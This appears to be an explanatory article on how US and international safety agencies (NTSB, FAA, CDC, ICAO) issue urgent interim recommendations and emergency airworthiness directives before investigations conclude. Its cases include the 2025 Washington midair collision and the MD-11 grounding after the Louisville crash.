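# Urgent interim safety recommendations issued before an investigation concludes

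## What is an interim safety recommendation, and why not wait for the final report?

An interim safety recommendation is an investigator's proposal for preventing harm, made while the investigator is still working out what happened. It is one kind of interim measure, which is any recommendation, order or guidance that an agency issues while the investigation behind it is still open. Three US agencies issue such measures. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents and recommends changes. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates civil aviation and can ground aircraft. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) investigates outbreaks and advises doctors and the public.

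The main reason to act early is that a final report can take a long time. After an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people, the NTSB issued urgent recommendations in under six weeks, but its board did not vote on the cause until almost a year after the crash. Airliners kept landing at the airport in the meantime. An agency that acts this early has to rely on partial findings, or what investigators have established before they settle the cause.

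### Why a final report takes a year or more

The NTSB gives slightly different estimates of how long its investigations last. According to its *The Investigative Process*, the agency tries to finish within 12 to 24 months. *Media Relations Following a Major Transportation Accident or Incident*, an NTSB guide for company press officers, puts the final vote at 12 to 18 months after the accident, and another NTSB overview puts the final report at 18 to 24. The agency doesn't guarantee these times, which depend on the complexity of the investigation and the agency's workload. Each year it investigates about 1,200 aviation accidents and incidents, plus about 60 accidents on railways, roads, waterways and pipelines.

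Investigators first collect evidence, typically spending four to ten days at the scene in groups that each take one subject, such as weather, engines, maintenance records or human performance. The NTSB also brings in "parties", organizations such as the airline, the manufacturer and the pilots' union, to supply expertise it may lack. A major investigation could involve more than 100 technical specialists and as many as a dozen parties, according to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Manual*. Sometimes investigators can't reach the evidence at first. After Air France flight 447 crashed in the South Atlantic in 2009, searchers needed nearly two years to find the wreckage, according to the International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, and the investigation ran until 2012.

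Laboratory work follows, though it overlaps with the rest of the investigation. Specialists read out the flight recorders, examine components, and run tests and simulations. The results often raise new questions. After seeing the engine data, for example, investigators may go back to the manufacturer for more information. A group that has finished studying the weather may still be waiting for the log books.

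The NTSB then sometimes holds a hearing where witnesses testify under oath. Near the end of the process, each party may propose conclusions, a probable cause and recommendations. NTSB staff draft the report. In major cases, the agency's five board members, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms, discuss the draft and vote. Their vote determines the probable cause, which is the NTSB's formal conclusion about why the accident happened. The NTSB publishes the full report several weeks later.

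The steps leading to a final report serve different purposes. Evidence collection and laboratory work protect accuracy, and investigators cannot shorten them much without raising the risk of a wrong answer. Review by the parties is mainly for fairness, because it lets a manufacturer whose product the report will discuss put its own interpretation of the evidence on the record. It also helps accuracy, since the manufacturer may know the part better than anyone else. A hearing serves both purposes, because sworn testimony adds facts and a public session lets outsiders test them. Drafting helps accuracy because staff have to work out how the evidence fits together. The vote probably adds few facts, but it makes five named officials answerable for the conclusion, and members can attach their own statements.

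The NTSB also protects fairness during an investigation. It alone analyzes the facts, and it forbids the parties from publicly suggesting that someone else may have played a role in the accident. All these precautions are appropriate for a final report on why people died, but investigators do not need all of them to warn that something is dangerous.

### Finding a danger without finding the cause

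A hazard finding is a conclusion that a condition is dangerous to everyone still exposed to it. Investigators can reach one without knowing what caused a particular accident. Probable cause is a claim about a single past event, so investigators must rule out other explanations for that event.

Investigators who find a cracked bracket in the wreckage of an aircraft may need months to work out whether the crack caused the crash or resulted from it. But if mechanics meanwhile find the same crack in five other aircraft of the same type, and the bracket holds an engine on, the danger is clear even if the first aircraft crashed for some other reason.

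In September 2022 a DHC-3 Otter seaplane dived into the water near Mutiny Bay, Washington, killing all ten people aboard, and the investigation produced both kinds of finding. According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendations* page, the crash happened because a lock ring was missing from the mechanism that moves the horizontal stabilizer, so a nut unscrewed in flight and the pilot lost control of the aircraft's pitch. Investigators also concluded that certain moisture seals, which the manufacturer had never approved, could make the same mechanism harder to assemble correctly and could increase the risk of it coming apart if the lock ring was also missing. This finding applies to any Otter with such a seal. The NTSB made a separate recommendation about the seals, and the manufacturer warned all operators about them.

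International rules rest on the same idea. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency with 193 member states, sets the standards for air accident investigation in *Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2024). The annex defines a "serious incident" as one whose circumstances indicate a high probability of an accident, and notes that the two differ only in their result. If two airliners miss each other by a few meters, investigators can conclude that the procedure that brought them together is unsafe, even though there was no crash.

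Investigators may also determine the cause of a crash and find nothing left to fix urgently, for example because the only aircraft with a botched repair was the one that crashed.

Engineers still need general causal knowledge to identify a hazard, such as what happens when a certain type of bracket fails. This is usually easier to learn than whether the bracket failed first on a particular flight. The FAA grounded the MD-11 cargo jet within days of a fatal crash in November 2025, without waiting to learn which part had failed first.

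A respectable argument for waiting is that an early hazard finding can be wrong. A mistaken finding may ground sound aircraft, damage a company that has had little chance to reply, or direct everyone's attention to the wrong problem. These risks have to be weighed against the risk of delay, which falls on people who usually do not know they are exposed. Whether it is better to wait depends partly on what the agency does with its finding.

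### Recommending, ordering and advising

A safety recommendation proposes a change to the organization best able to make it. The NTSB cannot order the FAA, an airline or a manufacturer to adopt one, according to Airways' *How NTSB Aviation Accident Investigations Work*. It tracks the recipient's response until it closes the file, usually after several years. It marked 14 of the 131 recommendations it issued in 2025 as urgent. Recipients sometimes refuse to make the proposed change. Shepardson (2026), in *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are 'unacceptable'*, reported that the board had rejected the FAA's responses to 11 of 33 recommendations from the Washington collision.

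Unlike a recommendation, an order creates a legal duty, and many years can pass between the two. The NTSB first called for automatic train control, which can stop a train without the driver, in 1970. As Sneider recounts in *NTSB's mission is to make transportation safer, but recommendations sometimes go unheeded*, Congress made a version of it compulsory for certain railroads only 38 years later, in 2008, after a deadly collision in Chatsworth, California. Those railroads finished installing it at the end of 2020.

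Advising people means telling them what is known about a risk and what they can do about it, and leaving the decision to them. The CDC does this when it issues interim guidance, which is based on data up to a stated date and which the agency expects to revise. The guidance is not binding, and a doctor who departs from it doesn't have to reply to the CDC.

An agency may do more than one of these things. The NTSB also issues safety alerts, which are only advisory, and sometimes works out a fix with the companies concerned without making a formal recommendation. For each agency, the table compares only the instrument that matters most for early action.

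| Instrument | Who issues it | Whom it addresses | Does it bind? | How it ends |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Urgent recommendation | NTSB | The organization best able to act, such as a regulator, manufacturer or operator | No. The recipient may lawfully refuse | The NTSB closes it, judging the action acceptable or unacceptable |
| Emergency airworthiness directive (emergency AD) | FAA | Owners and operators of the affected aircraft | Yes, as soon as they receive it | The FAA replaces or cancels it |
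| Interim guidance | CDC | Doctors, health departments and the public | No | The CDC revises, replaces or withdraws it |

If the partial findings are mistaken, a recommendation can do less harm than a binding order because the recipient can check it against their own knowledge and turn it down. An airline that receives an emergency airworthiness directive has to comply before it can dispute the findings. But recipients can also ignore a correct recommendation, which then protects nobody.

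### The international rule

Annex 13 applies to air accidents worldwide, and its wording determines what investigators must do early and what they may do. The current thirteenth edition took effect on November 28, 2024, and *Update from ICAO Accident Investigation Section* (Thormodsson, 2026) still listed it as the edition in use. Its standards use "shall", while its recommended practices use "should". A country that cannot comply with a standard must notify ICAO.

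ICAO expects a public final report as soon as possible, ideally within twelve months. An authority that misses that date must publish a statement on each anniversary of the accident, describing its progress and any safety issues so far. ICAO also requires a fairness review much like the NTSB's review by parties. The investigating country must send its draft to the other countries involved, including those that registered, designed and built the aircraft, and normally give them 30 days to comment, or 60 if they ask for more time. It must then amend the draft to reflect the comments or, if the commenting country prefers, attach them to the report.

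One reason not to wait for the final report is that in much of the world it may never come. *Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026), from the pilots' federation IFALPA, cites an IATA review of 203 accidents from 2019 to 2023, of which only 63% had completed reports. ICAO's *From Numbers to Data* (2026) reports that barely half of the world's accidents produce a final report, though in South America 28 of 35 did.

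A preliminary report, usually published about a month after an accident, states the early facts before the final report is ready but does not determine the cause. Annex 13 requires the investigating country to send one to other governments and ICAO within thirty days, or sooner when the facts bear directly on safety. The wording on informing the public is weaker. According to IATA's *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026), the authority "should" publish a preliminary report within the same thirty days for accidents that attract heightened attention.

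A preliminary report does not recommend any action, so it is not an interim measure. The NTSB treated the two separately after a freight train carrying hazardous materials derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, in February 2023. It released its preliminary report 20 days later. The agency's chair, Jennifer Homendy, said the final report was another 12 to 18 months away. According to Sneider, she also said the board would issue an urgent recommendation before then if it saw a problem that could not wait.

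The thirty-day rule may change. In January 2026, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2026) described a draft amendment to Annex 13 that would simplify reporting by dropping the preliminary report to ICAO's accident database. ICAO adopted the amendment on March 27, 2026, but its announcement dealt mainly with conflicts of interest and investigators' access to evidence and did not mention the preliminary report. The new text does not apply until November 23, 2028.

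The rule on preventive action is stronger than the one on publishing facts. ICAO requires the investigating authority, "at any stage of the investigation", to recommend to the appropriate authorities, at home or abroad, any preventive action it considers necessary to take promptly. This duty does not depend on a finding of cause. Investigators may, but need not, show a draft recommendation to the other countries taking part and invite comments. A country that receives a recommendation has ninety days to report what it has done or is considering, or to explain why it will do nothing.

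Under ICAO's definition, a safety recommendation never has the purpose of creating a presumption of fault or liability, which is part of why investigators can send one before the people involved have had a full chance to respond. Under Annex 13, investigators decide whether prompt action is "necessary", and the rule sets no standard of proof for that decision.

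## How does the NTSB issue an urgent recommendation, and do recipients act on it?

NTSB staff draft an urgent recommendation, the board members approve it, and the recipient decides whether to act on it. After the Washington collision of January 2025, the government accepted two urgent recommendations within hours, but the FAA had already put a temporary version of the main one in place. The FAA has been much slower to accept costlier proposals from the same investigation.

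### How a draft becomes a recommendation

An urgent recommendation usually starts when investigators on an open case find a danger they think other people still face. Their office works out the wording with the NTSB's Safety Recommendations Division. According to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*, the division tries to make each proposal actionable, effective and measurable. In practice, the NTSB has to pick a recipient who can make the change and describe the change precisely enough to check later whether it happened.

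The five board members then vote on the text. They can vote in writing on a circulated draft, so they don't have to wait for a public meeting.

The NTSB decides which recommendations to mark as urgent. In its *Safety Recommendations Data Field Descriptions*, the agency reserves the label for a "pressing safety issue" and expects recipients to act immediately. The definition is loose, with no minimum number of accidents and no required probability of another one.

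Congress came closer to setting a test for recommendations in 2018, when it told the NTSB to explain them more fully. The *Methodology* section of the U.S. Code (49 U.S.C. 1117) normally requires an investigation report that makes a recommendation to describe the process and information behind it. The NTSB must summarize the relevant evidence, any outside studies it used and the safety benefits they identified, and any examples it knows of where companies had already taken similar action.

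This information helps a recipient judge whether a proposal is sound, but collecting it could take weeks, leaving people exposed to the danger. Presumably for that reason, Congress added that nothing in the section may delay an urgent recommendation that the board has determined it must issue "to avoid immediate loss, death, or injury". This exception does not excuse the NTSB from giving its reasons.

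### Replies and grades

Federal law gives the Secretary of Transportation, whose department includes the FAA, 90 days to reply formally to an NTSB recommendation. The secretary must state whether the department will adopt all, part or none of it, and must explain any refusal. The deadline is the same for urgent and ordinary recommendations. The law sets no deadline for carrying out a recommendation, and it does not require private companies to reply.

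NTSB staff assess each reply and draft a classification for the board members to approve. These are the main grades.

| Status | What it means |
| --- | --- |
| Open—Await Response | The NTSB has issued the recommendation and is waiting for a reply |
| Open—Acceptable Response | The recipient plans a change that would satisfy the recommendation |
| Open—Unacceptable Response | The recipient disagrees, prefers an alternative that the board rejects, or is moving too slowly |
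| Closed—Acceptable Action | The recipient has made the change |
| Closed—Exceeds Recommended Action | The recipient has done more than the board envisioned |
| Closed—Unacceptable Action | The recipient still disagrees, and the board sees no point in arguing further |
| Closed—Reconsidered | The recipient has convinced the board that the change would not work or would create other problems, or had already complied |

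The grades measure whether the board is satisfied with a response, which is not quite the same as whether people are safer. A recipient who makes the change gets a good grade even if the change never prevents an accident, and a recipient with a sound objection can get a bad grade if the board isn't persuaded. An "acceptable response" may be only a plan. The "Reconsidered" grade is especially useful for urgent recommendations because it lets the board change its position if a recipient shows that the board misread the partial findings.

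### How often the NTSB uses the label

According to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2024*, four of the more than 130 recommendations the board issued in 2024 were urgent, or about 3%. In 2025, 14 of 131 were urgent, or about 11%. These numbers are small and a single investigation can produce several recommendations, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that the board lowered its standard.

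Five of the 14 came from two investigations. Two went to the FAA after the Washington collision, and three went to the Southeastern Pennsylvania Transportation Authority (SEPTA), which runs commuter trains around Philadelphia.

On February 6, 2025, a SEPTA railcar caught fire as its train left a station in Ridley Park, Pennsylvania. Four passengers reported minor injuries. The NTSB provisionally traced the fire to an electrical defect in one of the train's Silverliner IV railcars. SEPTA then had four more fires in the same fleet, two of them after it began trying to reduce the risk. The NTSB issued its urgent recommendations on September 30, almost eight months after the Ridley Park fire, and the investigation was still open at the end of the year.

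Investigators could reasonably have suspected a fault in one railcar after a single fire, but five fires, two of them after SEPTA had tried to fix the problem, gave them good evidence that the whole fleet was dangerous and that SEPTA's own efforts were not enough. An urgent recommendation can therefore come quite late in an investigation if the evidence of urgency emerges late.

The board has continued to issue urgent recommendations. In early January 2026, it sent five to the aircraft manufacturer Textron Aviation, according to Aviation Week.

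### Building the case after the Washington collision

The NTSB's reasoning is easiest to follow in its ten-page report *Deconflict Airplane and Helicopter Traffic in the Vicinity of Ronald Reagan Washington* (2025), numbered AIR-25-01. The NTSB dated the report March 7, which was 37 days after the collision, and published it on March 11.

On the night of January 29, a regional jet was about to land on runway 33 at Reagan National Airport. An Army helicopter was flying south on Route 4, a helicopter route the FAA had drawn along the eastern bank of the Potomac River, across from the airport. Airplanes landing on runway 33 have to cross that route. The two aircraft collided at about 300 feet.

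Under the FAA's charts, helicopters on this part of Route 4 were supposed to stay at or below 200 feet. Even when both pilots complied, an airplane following the FAA's runway lights down a three-degree slope would pass only about 75 feet above a helicopter flying over the shoreline at 200 feet.

The gap shrank if the airplane was slightly low or if the helicopter drifted west over the river, where airplanes are lower as they approach the runway. The FAA instructed helicopter pilots on its chart to follow the east bank, but it set no limit on how far from the bank they could fly.

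The investigators also measured how often airplanes and helicopters came close to each other, since a tight crossing would be less worrying if they rarely met there. There were 944,179 commercial arrivals and departures at the airport between October 2021 and December 2024. In 15,214 cases, or about one for every 62 flights, an airplane and a helicopter came within one nautical mile of each other horizontally and 400 feet vertically. In 85 of those cases, or about two a month, they were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically.

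The NTSB also had warnings from cockpits. Airliners carry a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when it detects a likely collision. From 2011 to 2024, helicopters near the airport triggered at least one such instruction a month. In over half of these cases, the helicopter may have been above its permitted altitude.

This evidence supported a hazard finding because it showed that the FAA's procedure left almost no room for error and that aircraft were getting close to each other every day. The NTSB could make that finding without knowing which pilot or controller had made a mistake on January 29.

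The encounter counts have weaknesses, though. They cover the area around the airport, not only the place where Route 4 crossed the path to runway 33. As the NTSB acknowledged in its final report, the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), they also come from radar data that don't show whether pilots were keeping apart by sight. A helicopter pilot who watched an airplane go by and passed safely behind it could still have added to the 15,214. The 85 closer encounters are harder to dismiss. (The final report gives these as 0.004% of operations, but 85 out of 944,179 is 0.009%.)

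The geometry of the route was better evidence of risk than the rate of collision-avoidance alarms because it did not depend on what the alarms could detect. Between February 2020 and February 2025, collision-avoidance systems near the airport issued instructions to climb or descend 13.9 times per 10,000 flights, compared with a national average of 21.7. That rate would have made the airport look fairly safe. But these systems do not give such instructions to a descending airplane below 900 feet, so they could not have registered the most dangerous encounters on the approach to runway 33, which took place at about a third of that height.

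In AIR-25-01, the NTSB wrote that its preliminary findings "suggest" that the separation was insufficient. In the next sentence, it concluded that the separation was insufficient and posed an "intolerable risk". It did not define "intolerable" numerically.

### Two recommendations, one to limit the harm of the other

The NTSB recommended that the FAA ban helicopters from the stretch of Route 4 beside the airport whenever airplanes were landing on runway 33 or taking off from runway 15. Runways 33 and 15 are the same pavement used in opposite directions, and in both cases the airplane crosses the helicopter route. Only about 4% of arrivals used runway 33 and about 5% of departures used runway 15, so the ban would seldom apply.

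It could still do harm, because police, the Coast Guard and officials responsible for keeping the government running in an emergency all relied on the route for their helicopters. If controllers had to hold those helicopters north or south of the airport until an airplane passed, they would have more aircraft to manage at once, which could create a new collision risk. Medical helicopters would not face the same delays, because controllers already gave them priority.

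The NTSB therefore made another urgent recommendation, asking the FAA to designate an alternative route for when that part of Route 4 was closed. This was sensible, but it shows how even a narrow urgent measure can lead to a larger task. The FAA could close a route almost immediately, but to design a new one it had to find a path through crowded airspace that police, military and civilian operators could all use.

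### How the FAA responded

Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy accepted both recommendations on the FAA's behalf within hours, according to Capital News Service's *On NTSB recommendations, FAA closes helicopter route near DC airport weeks after* (2025). On March 14, three days after the NTSB published them, the FAA (2025) announced that it was permanently closing the stretch of Route 4 and evaluating alternatives. It also restricted nonessential helicopter flights around the airport and stopped airplanes from using certain runways while helicopters on urgent missions were nearby.

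The NTSB had asked for a ban only when runway 15/33 was in use. The response went further, so on May 2 the NTSB classified the closure recommendation as "Closed—Exceeds Recommended Action". The recommendation was open for 52 days, while most stay open for years.

This is a good result, but weak evidence that an urgent recommendation can persuade an unwilling recipient. The FAA had already restricted helicopters over that part of the river on February 4, more than a month before the NTSB made its proposal. On February 19, it renewed the restriction until March 31. The restriction exempted missions such as medical rescue and presidential transport, during which controllers would keep civilian aircraft out of the area.

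The recommendation probably mattered most for what would happen after March 31. In its press release, the NTSB (2025) asked the FAA to make the prohibition permanent. Without that public request, the FAA could have let the temporary ban lapse or replaced it with something weaker, though nobody knows whether it would have.

The alternative route took longer. The FAA wrote on March 26 that it would develop a new route with airspace users, and the NTSB rated this plan acceptable. In January 2026 the FAA reported several changes, including a new path with a defined width and the removal of Routes 4 and 6 from its charts. It had still not sent its final response, and the recommendation remained open more than ten months after the NTSB had called for immediate action.

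### Did the early finding survive the full investigation?

The board voted on the probable cause on January 27, 2026, and its findings supported the hazard finding from March 2025. The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* page lists the FAA's placement of a helicopter route close to a runway approach path as the first element of the probable cause. The final report repeated the 75-foot figure.

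Later data suggested the danger was greater. In the 13 months to the end of January 2025, 523 helicopter flights used the northern part of Route 4, where the collision happened. According to the NTSB, 260 of them, about half, exceeded the altitude limit at least once. The planned 75 feet of separation may therefore not have existed on many flights.

The full investigation also revealed much that was not in the early report. In March 2025 the NTSB wrote that a controller had told the helicopter crew to pass behind the jet, and that the crew had replied that they had it in sight. By January 2026 it had established that the crew never heard the words "pass behind" because someone in the helicopter had pressed a microphone button for 0.8 seconds, blocking the transmission. This changes how one might judge the crew, but it doesn't alter the 75-foot gap.

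The board also found that one controller was handling both airplanes and helicopters, that the Army had not made its pilots aware of how far off their altimeters could be, and that the FAA had relied too heavily on pilots to see and avoid each other. The board could not have dealt with all of this in five weeks. The final report contained 50 new recommendations, 33 of them for the FAA.

Some of these concerned similar dangers elsewhere. The urgent closure did not address the clusters of close encounters that the NTSB found north and south of the airport, on the approaches to a different runway. In April 2025, the FAA had published a review of helicopter routes at airports around the country, but it left Reagan National for a separate analysis, which the NTSB had not received when it finished its report.

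### Where the FAA said no

The response to the final report was less impressive. In September 2026, the NTSB rejected 11 of the FAA's responses. The work covered by the other 22 was not necessarily finished, since an acceptable response may be only a plan.

The main dispute was about ADS-B In, equipment that receives position signals from other aircraft and can warn a crew about them. In simulations of the accident, the NTSB found that a system using these signals would have alerted the airplane's crew 59 seconds before the collision, while the equipment they had gave a general traffic warning about 20 seconds before. The NTSB wanted the FAA to require ADS-B In on all aircraft flying where they must already broadcast their own positions.

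FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford told Reuters in July 2026 that the agency could act on ADS-B without Congress but would prefer direction from lawmakers (Shepardson). In September the NTSB complained that the FAA had not indicated whether it would write a rule. Congress had not settled the matter either. The Senate had unanimously passed one aviation safety bill, but it fell one vote short of the required two-thirds majority in the House, which later passed a different bill 396 to 10.

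By then the FAA had also issued a directive to keep helicopters and airplanes apart and finished reviewing helicopter routes in four cities, with reviews under way in six others. But the NTSB had been asking for ADS-B In for years. In 2021, after two sightseeing aircraft collided in Alaska, it recommended the equipment for air tours and other small commercial operators. The FAA replied in 2023 that its existing rules were adequate, and repeated this in November 2024, less than three months before the Washington collision. The 2021 recommendations would not have covered the airliner or the Army helicopter, but in its probable cause the board still listed the FAA's failure to adopt earlier recommendations, including those on ADS-B In, as a contributing factor.

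The FAA's different responses may reflect what the NTSB asked for rather than whether the recommendation was urgent. Closing part of one helicopter route required little of the FAA, affected few operators and continued a ban already in force. Requiring new equipment means writing a rule and imposing costs on thousands of aircraft owners. The FAA might well have resisted an urgent version of the ADS-B proposal too.

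Recipients can also respond differently to the same request. After two midair collisions in 2015, the NTSB recommended that the FAA and three companies that run airport control towers use the accidents as examples when training controllers. The recommendation wasn't marked urgent, and it took little to carry out. All three companies satisfied the board by 2019. The FAA offered other training instead and wrote in 2022 that it did not intend to include the examples. In 2023, the NTSB closed its recommendation to the FAA and classified the agency's response as unacceptable.

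The FAA argued that instructors could reinforce good practice without discussing those particular accidents, which may be reasonable. The case shows that recipients can refuse for reasons other than cost, and that a regulator may defend its own judgment more firmly than a contractor does.

### When a warning meets an expensive remedy

The fuel tank recommendations after TWA Flight 800 show how long an expensive change can take. In July 1996, the Boeing 747 exploded off Long Island soon after leaving New York, killing all 230 people aboard. That December, with the investigation still open, the NTSB recommended that the FAA require design changes to keep explosive mixtures of fuel vapor and air out of airliners' tanks. One option was to pump in nitrogen, which doesn't support combustion. Until those changes were ready, the NTSB wanted airlines to make operational changes, such as keeping more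 fuel in the 747's center tank so it would heat up less.

The board finished its investigation in August 2000. It concluded that vapor in the center tank had exploded, but could not determine with certainty what had ignited it, though a short circuit was most likely. The recommendation to make the vapor less flammable did not depend on the ignition source, because a tank without an explosive mixture is safer against any spark.

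The FAA initially put more effort into removing possible ignition sources. An industry advisory group judged nitrogen systems too expensive for their benefit. FAA engineers later developed a simpler system, and the agency published a rule on fuel tank flammability in July 2008, more than 11 years after the NTSB had asked for one. Some of that delay produced a cheaper solution, but for most of it airliners continued to fly with a hazard the NTSB had already identified.

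An investigator can ask for a review, which is easier to accept than a new design. In March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 workers and injured about 180 people. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) investigates industrial accidents and, like the NTSB, cannot enforce its recommendations. In August 2005 it issued an urgent recommendation asking BP to commission an independent panel to examine safety management and culture at its US refineries, rather than to replace a particular piece of equipment.

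BP agreed, and former Secretary of State James Baker led the panel. It published its findings in January 2007, two months before the CSB completed its own investigation. The CSB had effectively started a second inquiry into possible problems at other refineries before it had explained every detail of the explosion.

Accepting an inquiry is much easier than fixing what it finds. BP complied in full with the urgent recommendation, which only required it to set up the panel. In 2009, however, the federal workplace safety regulator proposed $87 million in penalties against BP, alleging that it had failed to correct hazards at Texas City that it had agreed to fix after the explosion.

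### Do urgent recommendations get better results?

NTSB statistics suggest that recipients usually cooperate in the end, but the agency's success rate excludes recommendations that recipients have resisted and the board is still pursuing. The NTSB reports that it closed 113 recommendations as acceptable in 2025 and 12 as unacceptable, a success rate of 90%. At the end of that year, 197 recommendations to the Department of Transportation's agencies and the Coast Guard were open with an unacceptable response. The FAA accounted for 60 of these and for only nine of the acceptable closures.

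The same annual report lists 16 urgent recommendations that the NTSB closed as acceptable in 2025. That is more than the 14 it issued that year, so some may date from earlier years, or the agency may have counted a recommendation once for each recipient. The NTSB website gives lower figures for 2025, with 67 acceptable closures, nine unacceptable closures and only three urgent closures of any kind. The gap between the two sources is too large to calculate a reliable success rate from either.

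To answer the question, one would need to follow all the recommendations issued in a given period, including those still open, and compare how many urgent and ordinary ones recipients carried out and how long they took. Even a reliable count of closures in one year would not be enough. The NTSB's public database, CAROL, has the necessary fields; the NTSB says users can search by priority, recipient, status, date of issue and date of closure.

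A fair comparison of urgent and ordinary recommendations would also have to account for what the NTSB asked recipients to do. If urgent recommendations mostly call for inspections, closures or warnings, recipients could carry them out faster than ordinary ones even if the urgent label made no difference. Comparing similar requests to the same recipient would help, such as urgent and ordinary requests for the FAA to order an inspection. The comparison would also have to account for whether the recipient had already begun to act, as the FAA had in Washington.

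## How can the FAA ground aircraft before anyone knows the cause?

The FAA can ground an aircraft type before anyone knows why one crashed, because the law only requires it to find that a hazard exists. On November 4, 2025, a UPS cargo jet lost an engine and crashed in Louisville, Kentucky. Four days later, the FAA grounded every aircraft of that type on the US register. More than a year after the crash, the NTSB had not voted on the probable cause.

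Because such an order is binding, the FAA has to meet a legal test and follow certain steps, even in an emergency.

### The two findings

An airworthiness directive is a legally enforceable rule about an aircraft, engine, propeller or piece of equipment. Under section 39.5 of the federal aviation regulations, in the eCFR's *Airworthiness Directives*, the FAA issues one when it finds that a product is unsafe in some way and that others sharing its type design probably have the same problem or will develop it. A type design is the approved design that all aircraft of a model share.

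The second finding depends on the kind of failure. A bolt that a mechanic left loose endangers one airplane, while a part that cracked after years of normal use is probably cracking elsewhere. The FAA may have to judge which is more likely before a laboratory has examined the wreckage. A draft of the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives Manual*, which would replace the 2010 edition, directs staff to use other means when the danger is confined to one aircraft.

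The FAA doesn't have to wait for a crash to act. Boeing alone sends the FAA about 4,000 reports a year on problems with aircraft in service, according to Aviation Week's *UPS Accident Probe Finds Trail Of Missed Clues* (2026). About half describe potential safety issues, and 50 to 100 lead to airworthiness directives.

Once a directive is in force, an owner who ignores it breaks the law on every flight. The directive applies even if someone has since modified or repaired the part it covers.

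### How an emergency order takes effect

The FAA's *Types of Airworthiness Directives (ADs)* describes three ways the agency can issue a directive, which differ mainly in how soon a danger must be addressed.

| Route | When the FAA uses it | When the public can comment | When it binds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proposed rule, then final rule | There is time to consult | Before the FAA decides | On a date set in the final rule |
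| Immediately adopted rule | The danger can wait for publication but not for comments | Afterward | On a date set in the published rule |
| Emergency AD | The danger cannot wait for publication | Afterward | When an owner or operator receives it |

An FAA engineer first fills in a worksheet on the danger and the proposed remedy. Managers approve the worksheet, lawyers check the draft order, and a director or deputy director signs it. Under the draft manual, a grounding also needs approval from the head of the FAA's aircraft certification service, because it is expensive and attracts attention. The FAA also alerts aviation authorities in other countries.

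The FAA's lawyers have to be satisfied that there is good cause to skip public comment. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, an agency normally has to publish a proposed rule and consider public comments on it. It may skip these steps when they are "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". For an emergency airworthiness directive, the FAA usually argues that consultation is impracticable because people could die while it waits for comments. It must explain the urgency in the order and also find good cause for a separate exception, which lets a rule take effect in less than thirty days.

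In its draft manual, the FAA tells staff to use these exceptions reluctantly. An office that has been slow to deal with a problem can't cite its own delay as an emergency. Staff must also avoid "bootstrapping", or using an emergency to impose a long-term requirement that could have waited for comments. If mechanics need to inspect a part this week but can safely take two years to replace it, the FAA can order the inspection immediately but normally has to propose the replacement and consult on it. An owner who thinks the FAA has abused the process can go to court, where a judge may overturn a directive that the evidence does not support.

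The FAA then has to give actual notice of the order. Most federal rules bind people through publication in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal, even if they haven't read it. But the FAA's *Emergency Airworthiness Directives* page explains that an emergency AD applies only to people who actually receive it, and that the agency sends it to all known owners and operators of the affected aircraft. Under the draft manual, the responsible office has 24 hours after receiving the signed order to post it online, email it to the affected airlines and mail it to registered owners.

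The FAA then publishes the order in the *Federal Register*, normally within 30 days, to cover everyone who was not sent it directly. The published requirements must be identical to the ones it sent out. Otherwise, two groups of owners would be handling the same danger differently, and one might reasonably doubt that its own fix was good enough. The FAA invites comments when it publishes the order and may change the rule in response.

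Anyone can propose an alternative method of compliance, such as a different repair or a later deadline, if it provides an acceptable level of safety, but they can use it only after the responsible FAA manager approves it. In many cases, owners may also fly the aircraft to a repair shop, unless the FAA decides that one more flight is too dangerous.

If the FAA learns more, it can issue a new directive that supersedes the old one. It often labels an emergency AD an "interim action" to warn owners that more requirements may follow, but it doesn't have to add any if the evidence no longer supports them. Removing a directive altogether is usually slower than issuing one in an emergency, because the FAA normally proposes the removal and asks for comments first. This could take months, even for an order imposed in four days.

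### Grounding the MD-11

UPS flight 2976, an MD-11, was leaving for Honolulu with a full load of fuel. It had just lifted its nose when the left engine tore away, along with the pylon that attached it to the wing. The airplane climbed no higher than about 30 feet before crashing into an industrial area beyond the runway.

The final death toll is 15. Early reports of 14 deaths were correct at the time. According to the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Investigative Update*, the three crew members and 11 people on the ground were killed, and another person on the ground died of their injuries 51 days later.

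Boeing, which bought the MD-11's manufacturer in 1997, acted before the FAA. On November 7 it recommended that the three airlines flying the model suspend operations while Boeing did more engineering analysis, Air Cargo News reported. UPS and FedEx grounded their MD-11 fleets before the FAA issued its order, according to OPB's *Some UPS and FedEx planes are grounded* (2025).

The FAA issued its emergency AD on Saturday, November 8. It briefly gave its reasons in *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2025). An engine and pylon had detached during takeoff, the cause was "currently under investigation", and the condition could prevent an airplane from flying and landing safely. The FAA added that the condition was likely to exist or develop in other aircraft of the same design.

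The FAA published no evidence for this last finding. It may have had some that it didn't describe, but four days after the crash it would have been hard to rule out a maintenance mistake on one airplane. It justified not waiting for comments by citing the severity of the danger. An airliner that loses an engine and its pylon on takeoff may be impossible to save, so the FAA had good reason to act before it could say how many other airplanes were at risk.

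FedEx and UPS, the two largest operators, had already stopped flying the affected aircraft, so the order probably prevented few flights in its first days. It mattered more later, because without it the airlines could have resumed flights whenever they chose, and the holiday shipping season was about to begin. Similarly, under the FAA's draft manual, staff should not drop a directive because a manufacturer assures them that every aircraft already complies, since the unsafe design is still approved and an owner could undo the fix.

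On November 14, the FAA replaced the order with a second emergency AD that also grounded the DC-10 and the MD-10, an updated DC-10. In the published version, also titled *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2025), the agency wrote that these older models had a similar engine and pylon structure. A similar design can fail in a similar way, but this was a weaker basis for a grounding than the first order had, because the FAA did not report any cracks or recent failures in the older models.

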